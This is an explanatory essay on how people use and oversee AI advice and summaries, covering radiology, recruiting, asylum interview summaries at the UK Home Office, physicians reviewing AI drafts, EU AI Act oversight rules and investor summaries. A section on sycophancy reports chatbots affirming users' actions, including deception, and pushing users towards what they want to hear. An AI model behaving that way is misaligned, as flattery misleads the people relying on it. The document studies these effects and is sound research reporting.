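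Moehring told Krass that radiologists judged the strength of their own evidence roughly correctly but gave too little weight to the AI's evidence, while the fact-checkers in his other experiment mainly overrated their own information. Both groups under-used the AI, but for different reasons, so telling people that the AI is accurate might help the radiologists but would not address the fact-checkers' main problem.

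People have good reason to depart from an AI's advice when they have relevant information that it lacks. A radiologist who has read the patient's history may have such information, but Shaw and Nave's participants had none. An AI can also interfere with people's use of this information. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* describes another experiment with chest X-rays, in which radiologists without AI benefited most from the clinical history in the cases where it was most valuable. When the AI's prediction appeared beside the history, they benefited less in those cases than in others. Someone who reads an AI's summary instead of the source has less information of her own than these radiologists, because most of what she knows about the case comes from the AI.

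Format could matter too. The radiologists had a probability to combine with their own view, while the chatbot's users had a finished answer with reasons attached. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that counts against a simple rule that people ignore numbers and believe prose. Half of the 50 US physicians in the trial had access to an LLM for diagnosing written cases. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, a difference that could be chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, yet the physicians with access to its fluent text got almost no benefit from it.

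The cases in that trial resembled those in the Pakistani one, and physicians in both could choose how much to use the AI. The Pakistani physicians were offered recommendations on each case, which are harder to overlook than a chatbot that helps only if asked the right question. Their training could also have made them more willing to use an LLM. Either difference might explain why the Pakistani physicians relied on the AI too much while the other group relied on it too little.

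Longer explanations can make experts more accurate, as well as making an AI more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared formats for GPT-4's advice to radiologists, including wrong advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists were most accurate with a step-by-step explanation, and less accurate with a single diagnosis or a list of five. An explanation can give an expert something to check, but a reader without the expertise might only find it reassuring.

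Some of the contrast probably comes from the way researchers design the experiments. The mammogram, physician and chatbot studies planted errors in 30 to 50% of the advice on the main cases and looked at what happened when the advice was wrong. The radiologist study by Agarwal and colleagues used a real AI's predictions and looked at average performance. The two patterns may come partly from the same behaviour, because someone who always moves halfway towards the AI's view will look gullible in a study with planted errors and stubborn in a study of a good AI.

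### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less when an AI is more reliable, improving the AI could make decisions worse. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, set out this argument in a simple model. A recruiter sees an AI's signal about an applicant and works out the probability that the applicant is good. She can accept the more likely verdict or pay an effort cost *C*, measured on the same scale as the probability of being right, to find out the truth. She makes the effort only if

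*C* ≤ probability that the applicant is good ≤ 1 − *C*

With *C* = 0.1, a recruiter who thinks an applicant is 95% likely to be good accepts the 5% risk of error instead of checking. A more precise AI produces more of these near-certain cases, so she checks less often. She makes mistakes only when the AI is between useless and perfect, because she checks everyone when it is useless and doesn't need to check anyone when it is perfect.

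The model optimistically assumes that recruiters who make an effort always find the right answer. To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters had no AI, a "perfect" AI, a "good" AI that was right about 85% of the time, or a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The results cover the last 32 applications, which followed a practice round with feedback.

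| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so there is little sign that the 85% AI made anyone lazier than usual. Recruiters with the 75% AI took about 50% longer than the other two groups, but they did not click on significantly more sections of the applications, so it's unclear what they did with the extra ten seconds.

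The effect on decisions is weaker still. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the two AI groups could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the worse AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that also included their confidence, but that result was only borderline statistically significant. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking" and says that recruiters with the bad AI outperformed those with the good one.

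Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Users of the 85%-accurate AI would have scored more than ten points higher if they had accepted all its recommendations. They rejected 26% of them when only about 15% were wrong, so they rejected good advice in at least 11 of every 100 decisions. He thinks recruiters should not do simple prediction tasks like this one at all.

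Collins also points out that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". The wording might have changed their behaviour more than the ten-point difference in accuracy did. He doubts the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the effect on time.

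### Confidence and a missing step

All these experiments concern wrong advice. Omissions are harder to notice, and *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) tested their effect. The researchers asked 200 people to list the steps for organising four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants could request a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, but the researchers had removed one key step from each plan. The instructions warned that AI systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. The most complete plan for each event won $10.

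Participants were more likely to ask for the AI's plan when they were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI. Those who took its advice wrote more detailed plans, probably because the AI's text was long, but they didn't check it thoroughly and missed key information. Participants chose whether to ask, so some of these differences may come from the kind of people who asked. Someone unsure about planning a camping trip might have missed the same information without the AI.

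In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or no advice. Seeing the advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. This is a problem for people who read summaries at work, because a long, orderly summary can make them feel better informed even when it omits something, which gives them less reason to look for what is missing.

### An AI that agrees with its user

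Chatbots also tend to tell people what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including when users mentioned manipulation or deception. A sycophantic chatbot could push people further in whatever direction they already leaned.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either alone, after a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or after a chat with one that the researchers had told to be more sycophantic. The outcome was the gap between people who had started out on opposite sides:

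gap = (average choice of people leaning up) − (average choice of people leaning down)

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, a small effect. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but did not significantly widen it compared with no chat.

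Their explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. It also narrowed more for people who used AI at least weekly, which would make sense if they had learned to discount the flattery.

The gap can narrow without the decisions improving. On tasks with correct answers, the chatbot raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the movement was towards the truth. On tasks that depended on personal preferences, people may simply have moved towards the chatbot's view. In both kinds of task, they became more confident that they had made the best decision.

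Sycophancy may do more damage when people have a personal stake in being right. Conlon and Schwardmann cite experiments by Cheng's team in which people who discussed a past conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship than people who talked to an AI designed to push back. The experiments had no group without AI, so they don't show whether talking to a sycophantic AI is worse than thinking about the conflict alone.

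## Human review of AI summaries in asylum and medical decisions

Organisations that use AI summaries for serious decisions often point out that a person still decides. How much protection this gives depends on how often that person notices a bad summary. If a share *e* of summaries is seriously wrong or incomplete, and reviewers catch a share *c* of those, the share of cases in which a bad summary gets past the reviewer is

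*e* × (1 − *c*)

If 10% of summaries are bad and reviewers catch 90% of the bad ones, a bad summary gets through in 1% of cases. If reviewers catch only a third, that rises to almost 7%. The Home Office has released figures that give a rough idea of how often its asylum tool produces bad summaries, but none on how often reviewers catch them. An experiment with doctors measured how often bad summaries were caught, but not how often summaries were bad.

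### The asylum pilot

The Home Office tested its interview summary tool in two eight-week phases in 2024. In May and June, 60 officials had the tool and 15 did not. In September and October, 45 had it and 15 did not. Officials with the tool logged 334 cases and those without it logged 95, or about three per official in each phase. The saving of 23 minutes per case comes from those logs.

To see whether decisions got worse, reviewers checked a sample from each group with the department's usual quality assurance tool. They upheld a similar proportion in both, and none of the reasons they gave for faulting a decision concerned the summaries. The Home Office published neither the proportions nor the number of decisions in the sample, but the logs put an upper limit on how much the comparison could show. If reviewers uphold a share *p* of decisions, and check *n*₁ cases with the tool and *n*₂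 without it, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

If reviewers had checked every logged case and upheld 80% of the decisions, the margin of error for the difference between groups would have been about nine percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 73% could easily have been mistaken for chance. With 50 cases from each group, the margin would have been about 16 points. The evaluation's opening summary says the tools "did not appear" to affect quality, but its conclusion states without qualification that the summary tool had no impact.

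The Home Office also compared the outcomes of claims and found no significant difference for the most common nationality. It had too few cases to test other groups fully. Even a much larger comparison of this kind could miss reversed decisions. If summaries turned eight grants into refusals and eight refusals into grants, the grant rate would stay the same, but 16 people would have received a different decision.

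### Why the pilot could not measure missed errors

Technical specialists checked each summary before any official saw it. They removed 9% of the summaries because of inaccuracies or missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. This was a sensible precaution with real claimants, but it meant that the pilot did not test whether officials would catch the errors the specialists had found. Its results are therefore weak evidence of decision quality in a service where officials receive unscreened summaries.

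The summaries also included no references to the transcript. The designers left them out to keep the pilot technically simple, and the Home Office said it could reconsider this later. Some officials said they saved little time because they couldn't see where in the transcript a statement came from. References would help officials check a summary's statements faster, though they wouldn't point to passages the summary had left out.

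The evaluators interviewed 11 officials to find out whether they relied too much on the tool. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions or could influence them, since it did not replace any stage of the process. Their answers are weak evidence, because shoppers in the Amazon experiment seem to have underestimated how much a summary influenced them, and officials cannot know what they would have decided without one.

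Ministers and critics both quote the finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the survey after the first phase, which had 26 responses, it means six people. Only 42% of respondents, or 11 people, felt the summary gave them the right amount of information, although 77% found it helped them understand a case quickly. These officials had seen only the summaries that passed the specialists' check, so their answers can't be used to judge how people would respond to the ones that failed.

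### Where the 23 minutes come from

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the time saved by the summaries conflicts with the assurance that officials still read all the evidence. The pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, so in his view officials save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript.

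His argument is strong but not conclusive. The Home Office designed the tool partly to help officials refamiliarise themselves with a case. An official who read the transcript three weeks ago may need to reread it before writing the decision, and a summary could shorten that second reading without affecting the first. It might also speed up a first reading by telling the official what the claim is about. The published figure doesn't distinguish these possibilities from officials skipping the transcript. Software could record which pages officials open and for how long, which would be better evidence than the officials' own logs.

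### From pilot to everyday use

The Home Office had planned to introduce the summaries in January 2026, according to *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tools. On 20 April, Norris told Parliament that the summary tool was not yet in operation. In his next answer, he said it had gone live on 27 April.

In that second answer, Norris backed up the rule that officials must read all the evidence by citing regular quality checks on whether they have considered every document submitted with a claim. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that nothing requires officials to check the summary against the transcript. Both accounts can be true, because an official can read all 50 pages without comparing them with the summary. If she read the summary first, she may also pay less attention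 to passages it didn't prepare her for.

After the launch, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from April to July 2026, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. They also rechecked 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, and 30 of these failed the second check. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners' conclusion that 22% of the 203 summaries were unfit for use at the first stage and 15% at the second, both well above the pilot's 9%.

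The increase doesn't prove that the tool got worse, because the standard changed. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the new marking scheme, Illingworth reports, a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for that can't fail a summary by itself. The new failure rate is a poor measure of omissions, because a polished, consistent summary could pass without mentioning the event on which the claim depends.

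Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. That figure assumes about 70,000 cases over four months, an estimate, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote. The percentage checked hardly affects how precisely the error rate can be estimated. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the 15% figure has a margin of about five points either way, whether the total was 7,000 or 70,000. But checking so few summaries does almost nothing to protect individual claimants, because nearly every summary reaches an official without a specialist having read it.

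Officials can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The specialists found 30 unfit summaries among just 203, so officials either missed most of the bad ones or didn't report them. Illingworth thinks the low number mainly reflects how rarely people use voluntary reporting channels. An official who spots an error may go back to the transcript instead of reporting it. The number of reports therefore doesn't provide a value for *c* or any reassurance.

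High staff turnover could make catching errors harder. According to Electronic Immigration Network, a 2025 inspection of asylum casework found that officials who left had typically stayed only about 11 months. If experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, as it seemed to with the radiologists reading mammograms, human review is harder to rely on in an office where many staff are new.

It's also unclear whether the tool has improved efficiency as promised. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures don't show that the tool caused the slowdown. The number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June, so there may have been fewer straightforward cases left, and staffing may have changed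 too.

Any error rate measured in 2026 may soon be out of date, because the Home Office may have to switch models. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Accounts differ on whether the Home Office uses GPT-4 or the later GPT-4o. A new model may make fewer mistakes, but it will probably also make some that officials have not learned to expect.

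### The policy search tool

A second tool answers officials' questions about conditions in a claimant's country by finding and summarising government policy notes. In a pilot in late 2024, 50 officials with the tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case compared with 30 officials without it. Unlike the interview summaries, its answers included references, and the Home Office expected officials to open the full policy note. Every asylum decision-maker has had access to the tool since July 2025.

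The pilot's published results include users' confidence in this tool but no count of its errors. Two of the 39 people who answered the survey (5%) said they weren't confident in the tool's accuracy. Norris said in April 2026 that specialist testing was continuing. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that it had stopped.

In July 2026, a judge criticised the Home Office for refusing a Moroccan woman's claim based on a document that seems never to have existed. According to The Law Platform, the refusal letter cited a policy note dated July 2021 as evidence that Morocco could protect her. Nobody has established that either asylum tool produced the reference. Under the Home Office's process, a person made the decision, and they would have discovered the problem if they had looked for the note.

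### The legal opinion and the government's reply

In March 2026, Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, an opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Their central point is that both AI tools write new text for the official instead of just indexing the evidence. British law requires the official to consider all the material facts when deciding whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution. A tool that filters those facts can therefore affect the decision even if it never recommends one.

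Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out the main legal arguments. An official who relies on a summary without reviewing the underlying evidence may overlook something she is legally required to consider, or base her decision on a factual mistake. The Home Office may also have failed in its duty to make reasonable inquiries before using the tools, for example into their accuracy, their effect on decisions and the risk of discrimination. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after the case that established it.

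The first of these arguments is much weaker if officials read the whole transcript and treat the summary only as a guide. The argument about inquiries doesn't depend on how any individual official behaves, and the pilot's weaknesses support it. The Home Office introduced the tool nationally without first publishing evidence of how often officials notice a faulty summary.

The barristers' firmest conclusion is that fairness gives asylum seekers a right to know that an AI is summarising their interview and to see the summary, and that withholding this is likely to be unlawful. Turley confirmed in August 2026 that officials don't specifically tell claimants about the use of AI. Claimants would be useful reviewers because they know what they said and can notice when a summary leaves something out. Showing them the summary would take time, and some would need a translation, but claimants can already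 correct the interview record.

The opinion is legal advice to a campaigning client, and a judge could disagree with it. The barristers also assessed the tools against the government's AI Playbook, which sets standards for departments, including meaningful human control. The Home Office later confirmed that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and its explanation referred to the pilots. The pilots ended in December 2024, two months before the Playbook came out, but the national rollout of both tools came afterwards.

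The government's reply has stayed much the same. A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED in October 2026 that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. The spokesperson also said that officials cannot use the tools in isolation and that the department would publish updated evaluations. This answers the charge that a machine decides asylum claims, but not the barristers' main concern, which was what the official sees before deciding. If the live version's summaries still lack page references, it is also hard to see how they help caseworkers navigate interview records.

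Open Rights Group told WIRED that the independent inspector of borders and immigration has asked it for more information while drawing up next year's inspection topics. The inspector would not confirm which topics the office was considering.

### Physicians and planted errors

Some health systems now use LLMs to draft replies to messages sent through patient portals, the secure websites where patients write to their doctors. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how many mistakes reviewers catch in such drafts by giving 20 primary care physicians a set to review, with errors planted in some of them.

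PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, so *c* was about one third. The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, and that 35 to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unchanged.

The unedited drafts all still contained their errors and account for well over half of the misses. In the remaining misses, roughly a quarter of all reviews, the physician edited the draft but did not fix the error properly. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted these reviews as successes.

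About 80% of the physicians agreed that the drafts reduced mental workload, and 75% considered them safe. The same physicians missed most of the errors, which is a good reason not to judge a safeguard by asking its users. The Home Office's interviews with officials have the same weakness.

Fox and colleagues reported that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although automated checkers are much worse at catching omissions. A physician replying to one patient probably knows roughly what a good answer should include, such as advice to go to hospital if a symptom gets worse. An asylum official has no similar template for a stranger's life story, so the result may not apply to a long transcript.

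The experiment shows that a qualified person who reviews a draft won't necessarily remove its errors. But it was small, and its miss rate applies only to the errors the researchers chose. The physicians might have been more careful with patients they knew. The results also don't show whether AI drafts make replies worse overall, because physicians also make mistakes and forget things when they write without a draft.

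### Reviewing drafts in real clinics

Studies of live systems appear to contradict this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used the drafts 19.4% of the time.

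Part of the difference probably arises because clinicians in real practices can ignore a poor draft and write their own reply, which filters out some bad drafts before any editing starts. But the live studies counted use and edits, not errors, so the drafts clinicians used may still have contained unrecorded mistakes. The planted-error experiment shows that physicians can edit a draft without correcting its important errors.

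Careful review also uses up the time that AI is supposed to save. The scoping review found inconsistent time savings, even though many clinicians felt less burdened. In the New York system, the software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had more text to look through. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

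If a physician takes four minutes to write a reply and three to check an AI draft properly, the draft saves one minute. A physician who only glances at the draft for 30 seconds saves three and a half minutes. An employer that measures only speed would prefer the physician who glances, and that physician would also look better in a pilot study that reported time saved without testing what reviewers missed.

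### What each design can measure

| | Home Office pilot | Biro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 60, then 45 officials with the tool, and 15 without | 20 primary care physicians |
| Material | Summaries of real asylum interviews | AI drafts of replies to patients |
| Errors | Specialists removed the bad summaries they found | Researchers planted known errors |
| Main evidence | Time logs, quality checks, survey and interviews | What physicians did with the erroneous drafts |
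| Can estimate how often AI output is bad (*e*) | Roughly | No |
| Can estimate how often reviewers catch it (*c*) | No | Yes, for the planted errors |

If asylum officials caught one third of bad summaries, as the physicians did, the pilot's 9% error rate would mean that a bad summary got past the official in 6% of cases. With the 15% error rate from the later checks, the figure would be 10%. These figures are only illustrative, because asylum officials have different material, more time and a duty to read the transcript. Their catch rate could be much higher than the physicians', or lower if they use the summary to avoid reading a long transcript.

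A summary error that the reviewer misses doesn't always change the decision. It might concern a minor date, or the rest of the evidence might settle the claim. The formula gives the share of cases with an uncaught error, so the share decided wrongly because of one must be smaller.

The Home Office could measure *c* without putting any claimant at risk. It could take closed cases, prepare some summaries with a known omission or error, and ask officials to decide them as if they were live, with the transcript available. A comparison group would decide the same cases from the transcript alone. The results would show how often officials noticed the problem and how often an unnoticed problem changed the decision. Officials would need to do this during their normal work, without knowing which cases were tests, because people who expect planted errors look harder for them.

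### The duty of oversight in the EU's AI Act

Human review is becoming a legal requirement in the European Union for systems that the AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, interpreting their output correctly and being free to disregard it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias. This applies particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a human decision, a description that covers summaries as well as scores.

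Awareness is a modest standard, since physicians in the Pakistani trial were still influenced by wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a supplier could give users clear warnings and a button to reject the output without knowing whether they notice missing facts. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

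Whether an asylum summary tool falls under these rules is open to argument. Annex III of the Act lists systems that help authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, but Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. A supplier could argue that summarising an interview is just preparation, while a claimant whose summary left out the reason she fled would argue that it shaped the whole decision. The Home Office and the barristers have a similar disagreement, although the Act doesn't bind the Home Office because the UK is no longer in the EU. A tool that drafts messages to patients would generally count as high-risk only if it were a medical device that needs outside certification.

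Article 14 was originally due to apply to asylum systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the article would apply from 2 December 2027 to asylum and the other uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

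## How summaries redirect investors' and analysts' attention

Investors and financial analysts read AI summaries too, and their decisions leave better records than asylum or medical decisions. Stock exchanges log every trade, and anyone can compare an analyst's earnings forecast with what the company later reports.

Only some of the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers randomly assigned AI summaries in a forecasting task, on Chinese companies' investor calls, and in a test of students' memory of news articles. The figures on trading after newspaper articles and on analysts who use the data service FactSet are observational, since editors and analysts made their own choices in the course of ordinary business.

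### A withdrawn result

Summaries could help investors because company reports are long, averaging about 200 pages in China and a similar number in the US. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company disclosures explained stock market reactions better than the full texts did. The summaries also had a stronger tone than the originals, more positive for positive documents and more negative for negative ones. The researchers concluded that companies bury useful information in "bloat", and that an AI could help investors by removing the bloat.

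They withdrew the paper in October 2025 after one of them couldn't replicate key results, so its findings no longer count as evidence for or against summaries. Even if the findings had held up, a summary that matches the market's reaction wouldn't necessarily be a better guide to the company, because traders may have reacted to the same headlines that the summary kept.

### Summaries fitted to the reader

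Better evidence comes from an experiment that the same three researchers ran with David Kim and Eric So, described in LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*. GPT-4o wrote two summaries of each earnings call, one for people with little financial knowledge and one for people with college-level knowledge and experience of investing. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the raw transcript or one of the summaries. The plan, publicly registered as *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions* (Muhn, 2024), was for 1,800 participants, 600 in each group.

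Each participant read about two similar, unnamed companies and rated from −5 to 5 whether earnings would fall or rise the next year. The call transcripts came from 200 US-listed companies and dated from 2010 to 2022. Reading a summary matched to the reader's expertise, instead of the transcript, improved forecast accuracy by 18% for experts and 7% for novices.

Both groups gained, but the gap between them grew. That could matter outside the laboratory, since nearly half of the 2,175 retail investors surveyed in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) already used generative AI.

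The 18% needs some care because of how the registration defines accuracy:

accuracy = −|*outcome* − (*answer*/10 + 0.5)|

The outcome is 1 if earnings per share rose and 0 if they didn't. An answer of 3 becomes 0.8, which scores −0.2 if earnings rose and −0.8 if they didn't. This formula rewards bold answers. Suppose two people each pick the right direction 60% of the time. The one who always answers 1 or −1 has an average error of 0.48, while the one who always answers 5 or −5 has an average error of 0.40, about 17% lower. A summary could therefore raise readers' measured accuracy by making them more confident, even if they got no better at predicting whether earnings would rise, and this might explain part of the gain.

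Participants also divided a hypothetical $1,000 between cash and the two companies' shares. MIT News cites a TechCrunch report that people with summaries earned higher returns, but these returns were hypothetical and ignored trading costs. GPT-4o was also released after all the calls had taken place. If it recognised a company despite the missing name, its summary may have benefited from information about what happened after the call, which wouldn't be available for a new call.

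The withdrawal of the earlier paper doesn't apply to this experiment, which used different data and random assignment. But the two studies share three authors, so a replication by another team would be very useful.

### More questions on company calls

In *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures*, Wong, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested summaries on investors in a field experiment with Quanjing, China's largest platform for online investor calls. Most listed companies in China hold such a call after publishing their annual report, and anyone who registers can type a question to the managers. The experiment covered 1,105 companies' calls in April and May 2024. For 762 of these companies, chosen at random, the call's page linked to five key points that the Chinese chatbot Kimi had written from the annual report.

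The researchers also had Kimi summarise the reports of the other 343 companies but didn't post those summaries, so they could see how often investors would have raised the topics in them anyway.

Companies with a posted summary received an average of 19.86 questions, compared with 14.27 for the others, a difference of 39%. After adjusting for company characteristics, industry, province and date, the researchers estimated the increase at about 46%. Attendance didn't clearly rise, so the summaries seem mainly to have prompted more questions from people who would have been on the call anyway. For half of the companies with a summary, the researchers also labelled each point as good, neutral or bad news, which made no clear difference to the number of questions.

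The share of questions on a topic named in the summary rose from 50% to 57%. Combining the two results shows how the extra questions were distributed:

| Questions per call | No summary posted | Summary posted |
|---|---|---|
| On topics in the summary | 7.1 | 11.3 |
| On other topics | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Total | 14.3 | 19.9 |

About three quarters of the extra questions were on topics the summary had named, but questions on other topics also increased. The matching was loose because Kimi sorted questions and summary points into just 15 broad categories, such as "risks" and "innovation". A question about currency losses would match a summary point about a lawsuit if Kimi classed both as risks.

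The summary link received only 23 clicks per call on average, about a tenth of the number of participants, but one extra question for every four clicks would account for the whole increase in questions. Questions also appeared publicly once managers had answered them, so a question prompted by the summary could have given other people ideas for their own.

Investors who had asked no questions on the platform in 2022 moved towards the topics in the summary, while those who had asked questions that year moved towards topics it didn't mention. The latter may have already known what the summary contained, or expected someone else to ask about it. Wong and colleagues could track only people who had registered with an identity card, who asked roughly 69% of the questions.

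Investors were more inclined to follow up on the summaries' neutral and negative points, even though about 70% of the points were positive and only 10% were negative. That imbalance may reflect how companies write annual reports. When a summary was posted, managers' answers to investors were an average of 35 words longer and included more figures. Trading volume also rose. These are signs of a livelier call, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone made a better investment.

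### When attention moves and when it grows

A summary redirects attention when it changes which topics people think about. It can do this without changing their opinions on those topics, so a test of tone or accuracy could miss the effect.

On the Chinese calls, redirection did little visible harm because the total number of questions grew. If the share of questions on named topics rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the number on other topics falls unless the total grows by a factor of at least

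(1 − *s*₀) / (1 − *s*₁)

With shares of 50% and 57%, the total has to grow by about 16% to keep coverage of other topics from shrinking, and it grew by far more than that. But someone with a fixed amount of time can't increase the total. If an investor has an hour to think about a company and a summary raises the share she spends on the summary's five topics from 50% to 57%, the time left for everything else falls from 30 minutes to about 26.

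Four minutes can matter because a summary's topics aren't always the most important ones. Lee and colleagues' summaries of company filings reversed nearly a third of the verdicts that LLMs had reached from the full documents, so the neglected material can evidently be important.

### Summaries in *The Wall Street Journal*

*The Wall Street Journal* has begun putting AI summaries on some of its articles. Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp studied 1,734 of the paper's articles about 158 companies, published between July 2024 and June 2025. LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* reports that about a third of the articles had a summary. Ethier's *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI's Biggest* (2026) reports that the articles with summaries led to higher trading volume and stronger market reactions.

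The *Journal* didn't choose at random which articles got summaries. If it tended to add them to bigger stories, those articles would have moved share prices more even without them. A stronger reaction also isn't necessarily better. The summary may have helped investors absorb the news faster if the price jumps and stays there, but they probably overreacted to whatever it highlighted if the price falls back within days.

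In the second part of the study, the researchers randomly assigned business school graduate students to read news articles with or without an AI summary, then tested what they remembered. The summaries seemed to improve comprehension and recall of the full article, and drew readers' attention to the information they highlighted. Cho and his co-authors call the summaries "interpretive cues", which guide what readers look for.

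This result seems to conflict with Melumad and Yun's finding that people learn less from LLM answers than from web searches, but in their experiments the summary largely replaced the sources, while the students had the article in front of them. A summary may well help people who go on to read the article and harm those who don't. The recall test is therefore weak evidence of how summaries affect a trader who reads three bullet points on a phone and places an order.

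The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes a study of the investment site Seeking Alpha, where contributors can use AI to write whole articles. Trading volume rose by 15.6% in the minutes after a human-written article and by 8.0% after an AI-assisted one. The trading result at the *Journal* therefore doesn't show that investors respond strongly to AI text in general. The *Journal*'s summaries appeared above full news articles, so they could point readers towards reporting that was already there.

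### Analysts with more to process

AI systems that summarize documents can also find more of them. Analysts at brokerages, who publish research reports and earnings forecasts for investors, often want help with that search. In December 2023, FactSet launched Mercury, which lets them question its financial database in ordinary language and answers with charts and explanations. Existing subscribers could use it at no extra cost.

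*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch, using the difference-in-differences method described earlier for Amazon sales. Its 46,853 observations, each a report's coverage of one company, run from January 2022 to October 2024. After the launch, reports that cited FactSet used 26% more distinct sources, covered 24% more topics and applied 21% more methods of analysis, relative to other reports. They were also more likely to come out within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

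The forecasts in these reports got worse relative to those of other analysts. Xue and colleagues measured each forecast against recent forecasts for the same company:

relative accuracy = (median error of forecasts in the past 90 days − own error) / standard deviation of those errors

This measure fell by 0.157. If recent forecasts of a company's earnings per share had a median error of 10 cents and a standard deviation of 4 cents, the drop would add about 0.6 cents to an analyst's error. That is small for one forecast, but new forecasts in the sample beat the recent median by only 0.435 on this measure on average, so the drop removes about a third of their usual advantage.

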